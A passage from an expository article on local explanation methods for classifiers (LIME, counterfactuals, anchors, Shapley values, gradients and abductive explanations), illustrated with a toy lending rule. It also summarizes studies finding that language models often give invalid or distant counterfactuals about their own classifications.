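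R² on probabilities is also an odd test for a surrogate trained only on labels at the boundary. The gentle and steep versions of the lender's software have the same boundary, so exact attacks would produce the same pairs from both, and ABLE would fit the same surrogate. But within 0.2 of A, the gentle score ranges from about 0.51 to 0.52 and the steep one from 0.95 to nearly 1, so no single surrogate can match both. R² therefore depends partly on how steep the network's score is, which cannot be inferred from the pairs.

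Khadka and colleagues also write that the FGSM variant needs only 300 queries, compared with 5,000 for LIME, but 300 is the number of training points. The network has to evaluate each of the 150 copies, each flipped version and each returned version at least once, for 450 evaluations, and the two attacks on each copy add 300 gradient computations in total. These are minimums, because an attack that fails to flip the label tries again with a larger step. The total may still be well below 5,000. The HopSkipJump variant, however, would need 30,000 queries even at 100 per search, because it runs 300 searches per explanation.

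### Measuring how well an explanation points to the boundary

Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that no single fidelity measure suits methods that sample different regions. They treat each explanation's weights as a direction and move the input along it until the label changes. If the input reaches the boundary in a shorter distance with one method's explanation than with another's, that explanation describes the nearest part of the boundary better. This test is the same for every method and does not depend on the samples each one used.

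DBA had a shorter average distance than LIME on all four datasets in this comparison. On data about irregular heartbeats, the average was 1.03 for DBA and 2.92 for LIME, and LIME's direction never reached the boundary for 9.9 percent of inputs. On data about accents, the averages were 0.89 for DBA and 0.99 for LIME. Vlassopoulos and colleagues note that DBA's advantage is unsurprising, because LIME is meant to approximate the probabilities around the input.

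They also generated images of flowers whose class depended on two known conditions, much like the lender's rule. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DBA's weights had an average similarity of 0.93 to the better-matching condition, compared with 0.72 for a version of LIME adapted to the same images. This is better evidence than fidelity to a surrogate's own samples, because the correct answer was known in advance.

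### An input far from the boundary

Applicant B has an income of 9 and savings of 9. The nearest refusal is at an income of just under 4, five units away. Every label in a small disc around B is "approve", so a fit to the labels there would give both features zero weight. A fit to the scores would do the same in the steep version of the lender's software, where the score is so close to 1 that a computer would round it to exactly 1. Local Surrogate samples around the boundary point (4, 9) and gives income a weight of 0.85 and savings a weight of 0.

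This may describe a distant piece of boundary rather than explain B's approval. Khadka and colleagues assume that the nearest part of the boundary has the most influence on the input. But the lender could set its income threshold anywhere from 0 to 9 and would still approve B. The threshold affects how much income B could lose before being refused, which is a different matter from why B is approved now.

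Vlassopoulos and colleagues give three reasons for explaining the boundary alone. First, training usually aims at correct labels, so the classifier's probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Second, someone refused a mortgage may not care what would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what would have changed the decision. Third, the probabilities around an input can blend several parts of the boundary and represent none accurately.

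The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a badly calibrated score is still the score that the classifier computes. The second is persuasive when the decision depends only on the label. But if the bank also used the score to set the interest rate, a change from 0.62 to 0.61 could matter to the applicant. A developer checking why a score is unexpectedly high would also need to know how the score changes near the input, wherever the boundary is.

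For a linear model, the two approaches agree on which direction matters. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) argues that only the direction perpendicular to the boundary faithfully explains a linear classification, and shows that several gradient-based methods recover it. For nonlinear models, they can contradict each other. Vlassopoulos and colleagues used both DBA and LIME to explain a heart disease prediction for one patient. According to DBA, the number of major vessels strongly raised the predicted risk, but according to LIME, it strongly lowered it. The researchers attribute the contradiction to the methods' different goals. Chance may also have contributed, because LIME used only 500 samples, a tenth of its library's default.

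In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), three of whom helped develop Local Surrogate, conclude that explanations from different local surrogates are generally not comparable. They argue that researchers should decide which need a method serves before designing it. For example, a refused customer may want to know how they differ from similar customers who were approved, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination.

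For B, the boundary-centred answer is true and fairly useful. Throughout the disc centred on (4, 9) and reaching to B, the lender approves exactly those applicants with an income of at least 4. The main fault is in the presentation, because an applicant with an income of 4.5 and savings of 9 would get the same weights as B despite being ten times closer to refusal. Reporting the boundary point and its distance would fix this without extra computation, since the method has already found them.

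Sampling near the boundary would not fix the weight of 0 on savings. B is five units from refusal on income and six on savings, yet income gets all the weight. Changing the units could give all the weight to savings instead.

### An input equally close to two parts of the boundary

Applicant C has an income of 6 and savings of 5, so C is two units from refusal on each. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that the closest boundary point may not be unique, although the smallest distance always is. C's closest boundary points are (4, 5) and (6, 3), and the side Growing Spheres returns depends on its random samples. One run of Local Surrogate can therefore attribute C's approval entirely to income, and the next entirely to savings.

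Each surrogate can have perfect fidelity over a region that includes C. In the disc of radius 2 around (4, 5), which just reaches C, nobody has savings below 3, so "approve if income is at least 4" is always correct. Samples from that disc can't show that savings matter just as much to C. Poyiadzi and colleagues identify this problem in Local Surrogate. They note that one boundary point may not be enough and that the method doesn't define how large the ball should be.

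ABLE starts from many copies of C, so it reaches both arms of the boundary. If every attack finds the nearest boundary point, about half the pairs lie near (4, 5) and half near (6, 3). The logistic regression then gives income and savings equal weight and puts its boundary where they add up to about 9. This surrogate correctly shows that both features matter, and does so more consistently than Local Surrogate. But it implies that high income can make up for low savings. For example, it would accept someone with an income of 9 and savings of 1, whom the lender would refuse.

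Sampling around C has the same advantage and fault. A disc of radius 2.5 contains refusals on both sides, but the linear fit gives the two features equal weights, which again wrongly implies a trade-off between them. It would be more accurate to say that C would lose approval if income fell below 4 or if savings fell below 3. Finding both parts of the boundary requires a search that continues after it finds the first, and describing them requires something other than a single set of weights.

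## Counterfactuals and anchor rules

Counterfactuals and anchors explain a classifier's decision without using weights. A counterfactual is an input on the other side of the decision boundary, and it shows one change that would alter the decision. For applicant A, one counterfactual is an otherwise identical applicant with savings of 2.99, whom the lender would refuse. An anchor is a rule, such as "income at least 4 and savings at least 3", that defines a region around the input where the classifier nearly always gives the same label.

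### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommended counterfactuals for people affected by automated decisions, who can use them without understanding the model. They look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the score, y′ is a target score and d is a distance. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original input x. In practice, they minimise the sum for a fixed λ with a standard gradient-based optimiser, then raise λ until the score is close enough to the target.

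They suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance of past applicants from the feature's median value. If past applicants are spread evenly over the lender's square, the MAD is 2.5 for both income and savings.

Suppose the lender uses the gentle score (k = 0.1) and the target is 0.5. With λ = 640 or less, the best x′ is A itself. With λ = 1,000, savings fall from 3.5 to 3.32, and with λ = 10,000 they fall to 3.03. The lender would still approve at both values, because the search approaches the boundary without crossing it. With a target slightly past the threshold, such as 0.499, and a large λ, the search ends at savings of about 2.96, where the lender refuses.

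The choice of distance measure can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the closest inputs that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted the distance for how much each feature varies, the counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

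Dividing by the MAD also solves the problem of units. If the lender records savings from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the change in savings and the MAD both grow tenfold, so A's nearest counterfactual stays the same. But the distance now depends on past applicants. If most of them had almost identical savings, even a small change in savings would count as large.

For both Black students in the examples, the counterfactual changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network used race, because if it hadn't, leaving race unchanged would have given the same prediction and a closer counterfactual. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged doesn't show that the classifier ignores it. For example, A's nearest counterfactual changes only savings, but the lender also has an income requirement.

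### Why the result may not be the nearest

The inference about race relies on having the nearest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues call this a strong counterfactual, and they call any input with a different label a weak one. They note that counterfactuals usually come from heuristic searches, which guarantee only the weak kind.

Gradient searches, like HopSkipJump, can stop at the wrong part of the boundary. With the steep score (k = 10), a search for applicant B, at (9, 9), might start at (9, 1) and stop near (9, 3), six units from B, although the boundary at (4, 9) is only five units away. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out. They suggest offering the other results as alternatives, since the nearest counterfactual may change something the recipient cannot.

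Exact solvers, such as the one Khouna and colleagues used, can find the nearest counterfactual for trees and forests, but large neural networks usually need a heuristic search.

### Precision and coverage

LIME's weights come with no statement of which other inputs they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tried to correct this weakness of their earlier method. They explain a prediction with a rule R, a list of conditions that the input x satisfies. Two quantities describe the rule:

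precision(R) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies R)

coverage(R) = P(z satisfies R)

Here f gives the label, and z is a random input from the perturbation distribution. R is an anchor if its precision is at least the chosen threshold τ = 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the largest coverage is best.

The table gives both quantities for some rules that A satisfies, with z drawn evenly from the lender's square.

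| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Income at least 8 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Income at least 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Savings at least 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Income at least 8 and savings at least 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Income at least 4 and savings at least 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The rule "income at least 8" is not an anchor, because 30 percent of the applicants who meet it have savings below 3, and the lender refuses them. The last two rules are always right, but the last one, the lender's full rule, covers three times as many applicants as the other.

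A rule's precision depends on the perturbation distribution. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's features fixed and sample the others jointly from real data. If 95 percent of real applicants with incomes of 8 or more had savings of at least 3, "income at least 8" would count as an anchor. Applicant A might then conclude that savings don't matter, although A's savings are only 0.5 above the lender's minimum.

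A precision threshold below 1 also allows an anchor to extend across the boundary, and maximising coverage makes this more likely. The rule "income at least 4 and savings at least 2.64" has a precision of 0.951 and a coverage of 0.442, so it beats the lender's exact rule. But it also covers an applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 2.8, whom the lender would refuse.

### Searching for an anchor

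The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so Ribeiro and colleagues build rules up one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule, which covers every input.
2. Make candidates by adding one more condition that the input satisfies.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by drawing inputs that satisfy it and querying the classifier.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision.
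5. If any of them is an anchor with high confidence, record the one with the largest coverage so far.
6. Repeat from step 2, and drop any candidate that covers less than the recorded anchor.

Dropping candidates in step 6 is safe because adding conditions can only reduce coverage. If the only conditions available for A are "income at least 4" and "savings at least 3", the first round finds precisions of about 0.7 and 0.6, which are too low. The second round combines the two conditions and finds the lender's rule.

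Step 3 uses a method for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine. The method repeatedly samples the leading candidate and its strongest rival until it can tell which is better, or until any remaining difference is too small to matter. It therefore uses few queries on clearly bad rules. Each anchor in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to find.

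Sampling can show that a rule is probably precise, but not that it has no exceptions. If the lender approves all 300 sampled applicants who satisfy a rule, the rule's precision is very likely above 0.99, but the rule could still cover a small region of refusals. A rule known to have no exceptions is more useful because it gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary, which a counterfactual search does not. Under the lender's full rule, no refusal can be less than 0.5 from A. The counterfactual at (9, 2.99) shows that the nearest refusal is at most 0.51 away.

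### Anchors near a boundary

Each anchor on numerical features is a box with sides parallel to the axes. This shape suits the first lender's rule better than the second lender's, which requires income plus twice savings to be at least 12. Under the second rule, the best anchor with no exceptions for an applicant at (9, 9) is "income at least 1 and savings at least 5.5", which covers 40 percent of the square. The best such anchor for an applicant at (8, 2.2), who only just qualifies, is "income at least 7.6 and savings at least 2.2", which covers 19 percent.

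Anchor rules can become too specific to be useful when there are more features. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a person to whom a model assigned a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor for this prediction had nine conditions, including race, marital status and an age range of 28 to 37. It shows that the person is close to the boundary, but little else about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable in such cases, although its users may still apply the weights to the wrong inputs.

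They also tested whether anchors help people predict a classifier's behaviour, and found that the clearest benefit was that people knew when not to answer. The participants were 26 students with some training in machine learning, who could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of an income model, students shown an anchor made predictions for only 43 percent of cases, but all of those predictions were correct. Students shown a LIME explanation made predictions for 89 percent of cases, and 68 percent of those predictions were correct. Students also took less than half as long over each prediction with anchors as with LIME. After a second explanation, LIME users were slightly more accurate, at 90 percent against 87. On a model of reoffending, students did equally well with the two methods after one explanation, and much better with anchors after two.

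### Combining rules and counterfactuals

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which produces both kinds of explanation from one local decision tree. LORE generates the tree's training data with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and randomly alters candidate inputs and keeps the best. The algorithm runs twice, first favouring inputs close to x with the same label as x, then favouring close inputs with a different label. With the paper's settings of 1,000 inputs and ten generations, this takes up to about 10,000 queries. The resulting sample contains both labels and is dense near the boundary.

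The path that x follows through the tree gives the decision rule. The paths that lead to the other label give counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that x fails. In one example from the paper, a tree classifies a loan application from a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 as denied. Either an income above 900 or a different job would lead to approval. LORE reports both because each changes one condition, although raising an income by a little over 100 may be much easier than changing jobs. Minimizing the number of failed conditions is therefore different from minimizing distance. LORE also turns each counterfactual rule into a specific input, so the reader can compare the sizes of the changes.

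For A, most of the refusals in the sample would have savings just below 3, because the search favours nearby points. The tree may then have only one split, giving the rule "approve if savings are at least 3". This rule is correct near A but wrong for applicants with low incomes. Unlike an anchor, it has no measured coverage from which a reader could see that it is limited.

The tree can also be wrong about the input itself. Guidotti and colleagues report that it disagreed with the classifier about the person whose prediction it was explaining in 5.8 percent of cases on data from the COMPAS risk score and 7.5 percent on German credit data. A user of LORE could detect this error with a single query before relying on the explanation.

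### When a tiny change switches the answer

Applicant D, with an income of 5 and savings of 4, is like applicant C in being equally close to refusal on income and on savings. If D's income rises to 5.02, savings become the closer requirement, and the nearest counterfactual keeps that income but lowers savings to just below 3. If D's savings rise to 4.02 instead, the nearest counterfactual keeps savings at 4.02 but lowers income to just below 4. These two versions of D are less than 0.03 apart, but their counterfactuals are 1.44 apart and change different features.

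The same switch happens all along the diagonal line where the two surpluses are equal. If approved applicants are spread evenly, about 4 percent of them are within 0.1 of this line. For them, a small correction to the application could change which feature appears in the explanation.

An exact search makes no difference here, since both counterfactuals are correct. An anchor is more stable, because "income at least 4 and savings at least 3" is the best exception-free rule for both versions of D.

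### Recourse and robustness

Instability matters more when people act on an explanation. Recourse is a change a person could make to get the decision they want. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that a method that gives one explanation per input cannot always both provide recourse and be stable.

Here, an explanation is a list of numbers, one per feature, such as the weights from LIME or the difference between a counterfactual and the input. Suppose a user can move a distance of at most δ. An explanation is recourse sensitive if it points in the direction of a reachable point that would satisfy the user whenever such a point exists. It is robust if it changes continuously with the input.

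The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose a bank approves loans of up to 4 (in thousands) or at least 6, and refuses requests in between. Its score is (x − 5)² − 1, and it approves when the score is at least 0. Applicants can change their request by at most 1.5. Someone who asks for 4.4 can succeed only by asking for less, so the explanation must be negative, while someone who asks for 5.6 can succeed only by asking for more, so it must be positive. A continuous explanation must therefore be zero somewhere between them, where it gives the applicant no direction even though everyone in that range has at least one way to succeed.

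The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- The user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- For some output, the user is not yet satisfied but a different output would satisfy them.
- The input space contains a line segment longer than δ, along which the user is free to move.
- Distance is measured in a straight line.

Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method is both recourse sensitive and robust. But Fokkema and colleagues also prove that nearest counterfactuals have both properties when the model is continuous and the inputs that receive the desired label form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.

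The first lender's approved region is convex, so refused applicants get stable advice. An applicant at (1, 1) should aim for (4, 3), and a similar applicant should aim for nearly the same point. The refused region is not convex, since the lender refuses applicants at (9, 1) and (1, 9) but approves one halfway between them, at (5, 5). This is why the instability affects D, an approved applicant who wants to know what would lead to a refusal.

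Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise for most models more complicated than linear ones. They illustrate it with a system that rejects profile photographs if the person and the background are similarly bright. Making the background darker or lighter could fix this. For one rejected photograph, the gradient methods and the default version of LIME gave every pixel a weight of zero, so their explanations didn't show how to change the photograph. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should come first when the two goals conflict, and suggest reporting a set of options instead of one.

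Leofante and Potyka (2023) developed this suggestion in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*. Their exhaustive explainer returns every counterfactual whose distance from the input is within ε of the minimum. They prove that if two inputs have the same label and are less than ε/2 apart, the nearest counterfactual for one also appears in the set for the other. With ε = 0.1, both versions of D would therefore get counterfactuals for income and for savings.

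The guarantee covers only the nearest counterfactuals. Others near the edge of the set can still disappear after a tiny change in the input. The full set can also be infinite, with many nearly identical members, so Leofante and Potyka use an approximate method that keeps only counterfactuals that differ enough from one another. This method was more robust in their experiments than DiCE, a well-known method for generating varied counterfactuals, but it lacks the guarantee of the exhaustive version.

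### Language models explaining their own classifications

A language model can classify a person or a house from a text description, and a user can then ask what would have changed its answer. Asking takes very little computation compared with searching for a counterfactual, but the reply may be wrong. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such replies on problems small enough to map each model's entire decision boundary.

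The researchers built three sets of inputs, on income, house prices and heart disease, each from every combination of a few feature values. The income set, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 people, and each model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. Because they had a prediction for every possible input, the researchers could find the true nearest counterfactual by comparing distances.

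For every input, they then asked the model to change the description so that it would give the other answer, and submitted the changed description in a new conversation. Validity is the share of these counterfactuals that changed the model's prediction. Excess distance, calculated only for the valid ones, is how much further they were from the original input than the nearest counterfactual was, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

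For example, suppose a model that followed the lender's rule proposed savings of 3.2 for A. The prediction would stay the same, so the counterfactual would be invalid. An income and savings of 0 would be a valid counterfactual, but its excess distance would be about 0.6, so it would show very little about the boundary.

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, average validity on the income data was 97 percent. When they asked for the smallest possible edit, validity fell to 36 percent. Across all three datasets, the models found an exact nearest counterfactual in 3 percent of cases when asked only for a counterfactual and in 15 percent when asked for the smallest edit.

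OpenAI's o3 made both kinds of error. With the first request, all its counterfactuals were valid, but their average excess distance ranged from 0.16 on income to 0.50 on heart disease. When the target was a house worth more than $1.5 million, its counterfactual was the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, in 46 percent of cases. With the second request, only about 40 percent of its counterfactuals were valid, though the valid ones were very close to the nearest possible.

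Mayne and colleagues examined several possible causes. Random variation in the predictions explains little, since 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic is not the main obstacle either, since o3 always picked the closest of four points in a separate test. They also read 30 reasoning traces from the 70B DeepSeek model. None contained an attempt to predict the model's own answer, and many described the classifier as some other system. Instructing the model to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent.

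*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on six datasets, giving each model a specific new answer to aim for. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families. Validity varied widely between tasks, and on school mathematics problems it was below 10 percent for most models. In one case, a Llama model had to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

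On the mathematics problems, validity also rose significantly when the model could still see its original answer and the request for a counterfactual. Testing a counterfactual in the same conversation can therefore make it look more reliable than it is when given as a fresh input.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but on one of their datasets the 8B Llama model reached 33 percent validity and the 70B model 90 percent. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models did clearly better. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, tested on film reviews and sentence pairs, each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's own prediction. When the models first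 had to identify the evidence for their answer, their edits became smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important, but changed the prediction less often. Kalyvas and colleagues did not compare the edits with the nearest counterfactual, which is infeasible to find among all possible texts.

Nobody appears to have repeated the complete-grid test on models released in 2026, so the fall from 97 to 36 percent applies only to the seven earlier models. The closest newer evidence is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models predicted how each one would classify a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the prediction errors. But in about 6 to 15 percent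 of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. The study shows that ordinary verbal explanations contain useful information about nearby cases, but it doesn't show that the models can locate their boundaries.

Training may help models predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to do this, and they were substantially better at it than the base model, even in tests with planted hints, which differed from the training examples.

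Anyone who can query the model can improve on the counterfactual it proposes. Submitting that counterfactual in a new conversation shows whether it is valid. If it is valid but far away, as most of o3's were, and the features are numerical, it can serve as the second endpoint for bisection. The result may not be the nearest counterfactual, but it no longer depends on the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

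## Does every explanation depend on where predictions change?

Counterfactuals, anchors and many local surrogates use information about where a classifier's label changes. A short argument concludes that every explanation of a label must do so:

1. To explain a label is to state which features it depends on.
2. A label depends on a feature only if some change involving that feature would alter the label.
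3. A label changes only at the decision boundary.

Explaining a label requires knowing something about the classifier's decision boundary. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* similarly treats the important features as those the classifier uses to place an input on one side of its boundary.

The third premise is more secure than the other two because it is close to a definition. With numerical features, every path from a refused applicant to an approved one crosses the boundary. Yes/no features have no values in between, so the boundary consists of pairs of neighbouring inputs with different labels.

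### Changes to several features at once

The first lender, which requires an income of at least 4 and savings of at least 3, refuses applicant E, whose income and savings are both 1. Raising only E's income or only E's savings would not change the decision. If a label depended only on features that could each change it on their own, E's refusal would depend on no feature. The second premise therefore has to cover changes to several features at once.

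But "some change involving that feature" is then too broad. Raising E's income and savings while also changing E's shoe size would lead to approval, although the lender ignores shoe size. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) avoids this problem by requiring an irreducible set of features, meaning that changing all of them alters the decision but changing only some of them does not. For E, the set is income and savings. The method changes each feature to a value chosen in advance, such as the average, so it can miss features that the decision depends on. If average income and savings are both 5, replacing either or both of applicant A's values (9 and 3.5) leaves the approval in place, so A's approval has no explanation of this kind.

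*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of explanation, allowing features to change to any value. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the label if they were free to vary.

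| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 3.5) | Approve | Income and savings together | Income; savings |
| E (1, 1) | Refuse | Income; savings | Income and savings together |

A set of fixed features can guarantee the label only if it includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it missed one of them, all the features in that explanation could still vary and change the label. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sets meeting this condition are exactly the abductive explanations, and that contrastive explanations can be recovered from abductive ones in the same way. So the same features appear in both columns, and a label can be said to depend on a feature if the feature belongs to at least one of these minimal sets. This definition repairs the second premise.

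An abductive explanation implies something about the boundary, even though it doesn't mention any change. For example, "An income of 1 is enough for refusal" means that the boundary never crosses the line of applicants with an income of 1. Software can prove this by translating the classifier into logical formulas. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how the software assumes that the label is different, then looks for a minimal set of the input's values that contradicts this assumption.

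These proofs can be slow for large models, and the guarantee often requires so many features that the explanation is hard to use. One input can have several abductive explanations of different sizes, and *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) get shorter explanations by requiring only that the features make the label very likely on realistic inputs.

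### Explanations of the score

Applicant B, at (9, 9), is five units from the nearest refusal. With the gentle version of the lender's score (k = 0.1), B scores 0.62. Another unit of income would raise this by about 0.02, and a small increase in savings would not change it. The gradient at B gives both effects without a search for the boundary. If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.4, it would approve everyone, because the lowest possible score is 0.401. The square would then contain no boundary, but the gradient at B would be the same.

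Explanations of a score, then, do not depend on the boundary. They can also be wrong about the label. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features, each equal to 1, and the score

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃.

The system acts if the score is at least 1. Here the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. Yet A₃ never affects the decision, because the score reaches the threshold whenever A₁ or A₂ is present, and A₃ adds nothing to the score when both are absent.

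Computing Shapley values for the decision itself fixes this error, because A₃ then gets 0. But A₁ and A₂ get 0.5 each, as they would if the system acted only when both were present. The lender's applicants show the same ambiguity. A's two features each get 0.5 when the baseline is someone with no income or savings, and E's each get −0.5 when the baseline is someone at (10, 10). Although these Shapley values are equal in size, replacing either of A's feature values would reverse the approval, while E's refusal stands unless both feature values change.

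McTavish, Boner and colleagues write in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) that methods such as SHAP (software that estimates Shapley values) and LIME "evaluate only the decision boundary". This is true for the trees in their paper, which output labels, but not in general. LIME gives savings different weights under the gentle and steep versions of the lender's score, even though both versions have the same boundary.

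Scores can still provide some information about labels without anyone locating the boundary. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck prove that, if some features are fixed and the others vary, the share of cases that keep a positive label is greater than

(average score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold).

If the average is 0.8, the maximum is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, more than 75 percent of cases keep the label, but the result does not show which cases change.

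### Taking the slope at the boundary

A gradient can also point towards a boundary that isn't there. Suppose the lender's score is m, the smaller of income minus 4 and savings minus 3. For E these are −3 and −2, so m is −3 and only income affects it. Following the gradient means raising income alone, which leads to (4, 1), where the lender still refuses. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* describes the same fault in piecewise linear neural networks. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary that the input's linear piece would have if it extended far enough, but the network may switch to another piece before reaching that boundary.

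The paper proposes two remedies. A boundary-based saliency map takes the gradient at the nearest input with a different label. Boundary-based integrated gradients average the gradient along the line from that input to the original, then multiply each feature's average by the change in that feature. Both methods look for the nearest input by running several adversarial attacks and keeping the closest result.

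Neither remedy works for E. The nearest approved applicant is at (4, 3), the corner of the boundary, where the slope is undefined. Along the line back to E, the shortfall in income is always larger than the shortfall in savings, so the integrated method gives income −3 and savings 0. The displacement from E to the corner, 3 in income and 2 in savings, correctly includes both. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) explains predictions with this kind of displacement. It finds the nearest boundary point in the network's internal feature space and maps it back to an input, although that input may not be the nearest boundary point in the original features.

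*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* tested the methods on 1,500 ImageNet pictures by measuring what share of the attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object. For an ordinary network, boundary-based integrated gradients scored 0.54, while the boundary-based saliency map and the plain gradient both scored 0.47. Moving to the boundary therefore improved the score only when the method also added up gradients along the way. A simpler method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture scored 0.55. For a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, the integrated method scored 0.74 and the next best method scored 0.65.

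Human-drawn bounding boxes show where people see the object, which may not be what the network uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against judging faithfulness by human labels for this reason. An explanation that correctly showed the network relying on a misleading background would score badly against the boxes.

The paper's theory is more useful for deciding when a plain gradient is good enough. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. On ImageNet, the average difference was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for one of the robust networks. Paiton and colleagues found that how a network is trained affects the distance and curvature of its boundary much more than its architecture or accuracy does, so the usefulness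 of plain gradients probably depends largely on training too.

### One boundary, two procedures

The two trees for the first lender's rule test income and savings in opposite orders, but each applicant gets the same label from both. A method that uses only labels therefore gives the same explanation for both trees, apart from sampling noise.

But if E's savings are missing from the form, the tree that tests savings first cannot continue, while the other can still refuse E on income alone. The order of the tests also matters if one feature costs more to obtain than the other. McTavish, Rudin and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent and point out that training software usually picks one of them arbitrarily.

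Which feature is tested first affects a common measure of feature importance, which adds up how much the tests on each feature reduce the mixing of labels. With applicants spread evenly over the square, income scores 0.235 and savings 0.252 in the income-first tree, compared with 0.336 and 0.151 in the savings-first tree. The two trees could therefore lead a reader to opposite conclusions about which requirement matters more, although the lender's policy is the same.

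Decision trees that differ in structure but make the same predictions are common. McTavish and colleagues listed all trees with up to three levels of tests that performed close to the best on the COMPAS court records. They found about 12,800 trees but only about 2,100 different sets of predictions. They rewrite each tree as a minimal list of sufficient conditions, which removes the order of the tests. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast way to check whether two trees are equivalent. The check compares every path in one tree with every path in the other, and reports a difference only if some input could follow two paths that end in different labels.

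Even the path a decision tree follows is not always a minimal explanation. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 9 passes the savings test and then fails the income test, but the income alone is enough for refusal. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the number of unnecessary features in a path can grow with the number of features in the data, and argues that even optimal transparent models need explaining.

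Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning process. They identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The lender's trees are a counterexample. Their printouts differ although their decisions agree, so the assumption would imply that printing out a tree is an unfaithful way to explain it. A test that compares only predictions can therefore show that an explanation is faithful to a model's behaviour, but not that it is faithful to the model's procedure.

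### Prototypes and past cases

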